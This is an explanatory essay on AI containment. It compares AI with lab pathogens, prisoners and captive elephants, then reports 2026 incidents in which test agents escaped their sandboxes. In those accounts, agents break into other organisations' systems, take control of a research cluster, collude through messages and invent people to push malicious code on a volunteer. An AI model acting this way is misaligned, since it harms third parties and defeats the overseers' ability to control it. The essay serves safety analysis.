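Containment uses barriers to limit an AI's options without shaping its motives, so it could keep people safe whatever those motives are, even if training has failed and nobody has noticed. For example, if supervisors run a dangerous program because they wrongly think it is safe, it will do less damage on a computer that isn't connected to anything important.

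How well a barrier holds depends partly on whether what is behind it can look for a way out. A prisoner may spend years looking, and an AI agent can look too, but a virus can't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a building's staff leave a door open 100 times a year. A virus gets out only if it is on someone's glove, which might be true in one of every 100 such mistakes, so it escapes about once a year. A prisoner watching the doors could leave the first time one was left open.

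### Pathogens

Laboratories that handle dangerous germs use sealed rooms, filtered air and strict routines, but germs still get out. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* cites a count of 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021 in which laboratory workers caught an infection or a pathogen escaped. The incidents involved 51 pathogens. Eight of the incidents were fatal, and staff had made procedural errors in 69.3 per cent of all 309. After the 2003 epidemic, the SARS virus escaped six times from laboratories in Singapore, Taiwan and China, four of them from the same Chinese laboratory.

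The true number of incidents is probably much higher. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds that no earlier list is complete, partly because the lists depend on people reporting their own accidents. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine incidents that led to infections in Canada, where laboratories must report by law. That is about 1.5 a year, compared with 14 a year in the worldwide count. Canada is unlikely to have a tenth of the world's laboratory infections, so the worldwide count probably misses most infections elsewhere. Most of the infected Canadians were well educated and had years of experience with pathogens, so expertise doesn't prevent such mistakes.

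According to *A Review of Laboratory-Acquired Infections in the Asia-Pacific*, many experts think that pathogens are unlikely to escape where regulation is strong and well enforced. The recorded escapes are compatible with this view, because a small risk at each laboratory will still produce some escapes if thousands of them operate for decades.

### Prisoners and elephants

In *The Society of Captives* (1958), the sociologist Gresham Sykes described a maximum-security prison in Trenton, New Jersey, where about 1,200 prisoners heavily outnumbered the guards. The guards had almost total formal power, but they couldn't get the prisoners to work, wash and move around the prison every day by force alone. Threats had little effect on men who had already lost most of what the prison could take away. An AI that expects its owner to delete it anyway would be similarly hard to deter.

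The guards therefore bargained with the prisoners. Their superiors judged them by how orderly their cell blocks were, so they overlooked small offences to win the goodwill they needed. They also let trusted prisoners take over some of their chores, even checking cells and locking doors. Sykes thought that an attempt by officials to take back control helped cause riots at the prison in 1952.

The walls mostly held, however, as they do in many prisons today. Prisons in England and Wales hold more than 80,000 people, and only a handful escape each year, not counting those who walk out of open prisons. Staff release far more by mistake: 262 in the year to March 2025, up from 115 the year before.

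The guards Sykes studied lost much of their control over what prisoners did inside, but they still kept them from escaping. Preventing escape would be less reassuring with an AI, which could do harm without leaving its computer, for example by sabotaging the safety research it was helping with. Prisoners are also no cleverer than guards, who can call on the police and the army. The study is therefore better evidence of what happens when captors need their captives' cooperation than of whether people could contain something more intelligent than themselves.

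Captive elephants are stronger than their handlers but less intelligent. The zoo manager John Lehnhardt estimated in 1991 that elephants killed about one handler a year in the United States, where about 600 people did the job. That is roughly 170 deaths a year per 100,000 handlers, dozens of times the average for American workers. An elephant may obey for years before it kills someone, so past obedience is weak evidence that an elephant is safe.

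In 2011 the Association of Zoos and Aquariums told its members to stop routinely letting keepers share a space with elephants, and gave them until 2014 to comply. Keepers now do most of their work through a barrier. They can still wash an elephant or treat its feet, and they reward it with food for coming close. This makes keepers safer with little harm to the elephants' care, but it works because people understand the barrier better than elephants do.

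### Can a program detect every harmful program?

A barrier that let nothing through would make an AI useless, so developers would prefer one that blocked harmful actions and allowed all others. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no such barrier is possible for a superintelligence.

Alfonseca and colleagues base their argument on the halting problem, which is to decide whether a program will eventually finish or run for ever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no procedure can solve this problem for every program and input. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm detector could solve it, so no such detector can exist.

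Suppose that someone has a detector that always works out, in a finite time, whether a program will harm people. Take any program $T$ and any input $I$, and write a new program with two steps:

1. Run $T$ on $I$, sealed off from the world so that it can't hurt anyone.
2. If $T$ finishes, do something that harms people.

The new program harms people if $T$ finishes and is harmless if $T$ runs forever. The detector's result for the new program would therefore show whether $T$ finishes. Since this would work for every $T$ and $I$, the detector would solve the halting problem. Turing proved that no program can do this, so the detector can't exist.

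The proof is correct, but developers need a guarantee only for the system they build, not for every program. Engineers already prove that some programs, such as those that schedule trains, are safe. Alfonseca and colleagues reply that these methods work only on very restricted programs, whereas a superintelligence meant to tackle epidemics or poverty would need to be able to run any program and respond to the state of the whole world. This is a serious practical objection, but it doesn't follow from the proof.

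Developers could also accept some false alarms. A gate that blocked every action it couldn't prove harmless would never let a harmful one through. The theorem implies that it would also block some harmless actions, but doesn't determine how many. The AI would still be very useful if the gate blocked 2 per cent of them, but if it blocked 98 per cent, the AI's owners would be tempted to switch the gate off.

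Later results on one of the paper's examples support both sides. A "busy beaver" is the program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among very small programs of the same size. No general procedure can identify busy beavers. In 2016 the best known program with five states (roughly, five instructions) wrote 4,098 symbols in 47,176,870 steps, but about 40 other programs might still have beaten it. In 2024 an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved that none did. So a problem with no general solution can still be solved in a particular case. But the same group found a program with only six states for which the question of whether it ever stops depends on an unsolved problem in mathematics, and an AI is enormously more complicated.

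The theorem doesn't apply to containment methods that don't require predicting a program's behaviour, such as unplugging the computer it runs on.

### AI agents in hacking tests

Developers test their models' hacking ability before release, usually with some safeguards switched off. In 2026, agents in several such tests reached other organisations' systems. The table is based on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* and, for Google, ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

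| Whose test | What the agents reached | Who noticed, and when | Who stopped them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Dozens of Hugging Face's servers, some private data, and OpenAI's own research systems | Hugging Face, within five days of the break-in on 11 July; OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July | Each company, on its own systems |
| Anthropic | Systems of three organisations, including a database of real records | Anthropic, in July, about three months after the earliest case | One model stopped itself; nobody intervened in the most serious case |
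| Google | Systems of three companies, in May | Irregular, a testing firm, told the affected developers in late July | The model itself, according to Google |
| AISI | A public software project and people connected with it | AISI's security team, on 28 July, three days after the activity began | AISI, within an hour of the alert |

Meta reported a similar case on 5 August, in which its model broke into another organisation's systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), The Information reported that the model also altered the organisation's internal environment. WUWM (2026) reports that Meta would not give further details.

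Human error made most of these cases possible. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, they did. Irregular says in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that it invented a company name for a test without realising that the name matched a real internet address. It attributes the cases its customers disclosed to the same underlying problem. AISI had given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, and admits that it was too slow to reconsider this as models improved.

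The agents' skill played a larger part in OpenAI's case, because they found previously unknown security flaws, but people also made mistakes. An OpenAI team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, and the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not understand how serious this was. OpenAI wasn't using its software for monitoring models' written reasoning on these tests. The company believes the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. *An OpenAI test model escaped and broke into a real company’s servers* (Gold, 2026) reports that Hugging Face told the police about the intrusion before it knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

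The agents mostly seem to have been trying to pass their tests, not to gain freedom or power. OpenAI had set 898 hacking tasks, 198 of which its models had never solved. Agents that were supposed to work alone left one another messages about their tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in. Another hesitated, then carried on when a different agent told it to go ahead. This is early evidence that separate AIs can collude without anyone intending it, though they can also disagree.

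Containment depended partly on the agents' motives when it should have depended on barriers. One of Anthropic's models went on attacking a company after recognising that it was real, another persuaded itself that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped when it realised that its target was real. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled cases. In AISI's most serious case, an agent invented people to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code. The volunteer refused, but a more persuasive agent might have succeeded.

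These accounts come mostly from the organisations whose tests went wrong. OpenAI invited the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate, but according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), it asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. Google confirmed its case in September only after The Wall Street Journal reported it, according to Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm*. Google said it hadn't needed to announce the case because its safety checks had worked. Other cases have probably gone unnoticed or undisclosed, as with laboratory infections.

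There has been at least one more case since October. WorkOS, which makes tools for software developers, said on 6 November that an AI agent had taken customer records from its internal sales tool. Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS AI Agent Escaped Sandbox, Pulled Customer Data* (2026) reports that a researcher had come forward to say the agent had escaped from their test. The agent first got in on 25 October. WorkOS noticed five days later, when the agent took records in bulk, and cut off access to the tool.

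### Stopping the agents

People could still stop all these agents once they knew about them. Anthropic halted its hacking tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says that the incidents also led to a temporary halt in training. OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model that had led the attack on Hugging Face. It also paused part of the training for models it planned to release, and in late August it was still holding back its largest planned training run.

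These pauses are encouraging because the companies made them despite losing time and money. They worked because the developers still controlled the computers the models ran on. Switching off those computers would not stop an AI that had already copied itself elsewhere. Anthropic reports that none of its models tried this, but OpenAI's agents gained full administrative control of one of the company's research clusters before anyone stopped them.

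People also have to act quickly. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. It hopes eventually to shut such activity down automatically.

Even very rare failures add up. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model broke into real systems, or about one in 23,500. At that rate, a million runs would be expected to include about 43 break-ins. Egan reports that Hinton said on a panel in August 2026 that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time.

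### Does usefulness erode containment?

Sykes's guards gave up some of their power because they needed the prisoners to do things for them. Developers leave openings in their barriers for a similar reason. Irregular argues that some tests need internet access to be realistic, because real attackers have it. OpenAI's agents needed a way to install software, and they escaped through it. After the attack, OpenAI tightened its controls "at the cost of research velocity".

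Each thing an AI needs to be useful may require another opening in its containment. If each opening has a 1 per cent chance of failing in a year, independently of the others, a system with one opening has a 99 per cent chance of staying sealed for the year, but a system with 50 has only about a 61 per cent chance. An agent that looks for the weakest opening would be more likely to escape than these figures suggest.

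Unlike the prison guards, who needed the prisoners' goodwill, developers in 2026 didn't have to bargain with their agents and could switch them off without fearing a riot. The elephants' keepers show that a well-designed barrier can leave room for useful work. Developers might similarly let an AI analyse medical data on an isolated computer, although isolating an AI meant to run a business would be harder.

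The dependence may grow, however. Hugging Face used AI to help detect and stop the July attack, and OpenAI is investing in ways for its own models to keep testing the barriers around its research systems. This is sensible, because people are too slow to check everything. But it resembles the Trenton guards letting trusted prisoners lock the doors, and it is safe only while someone other than the models can check that the barriers work.
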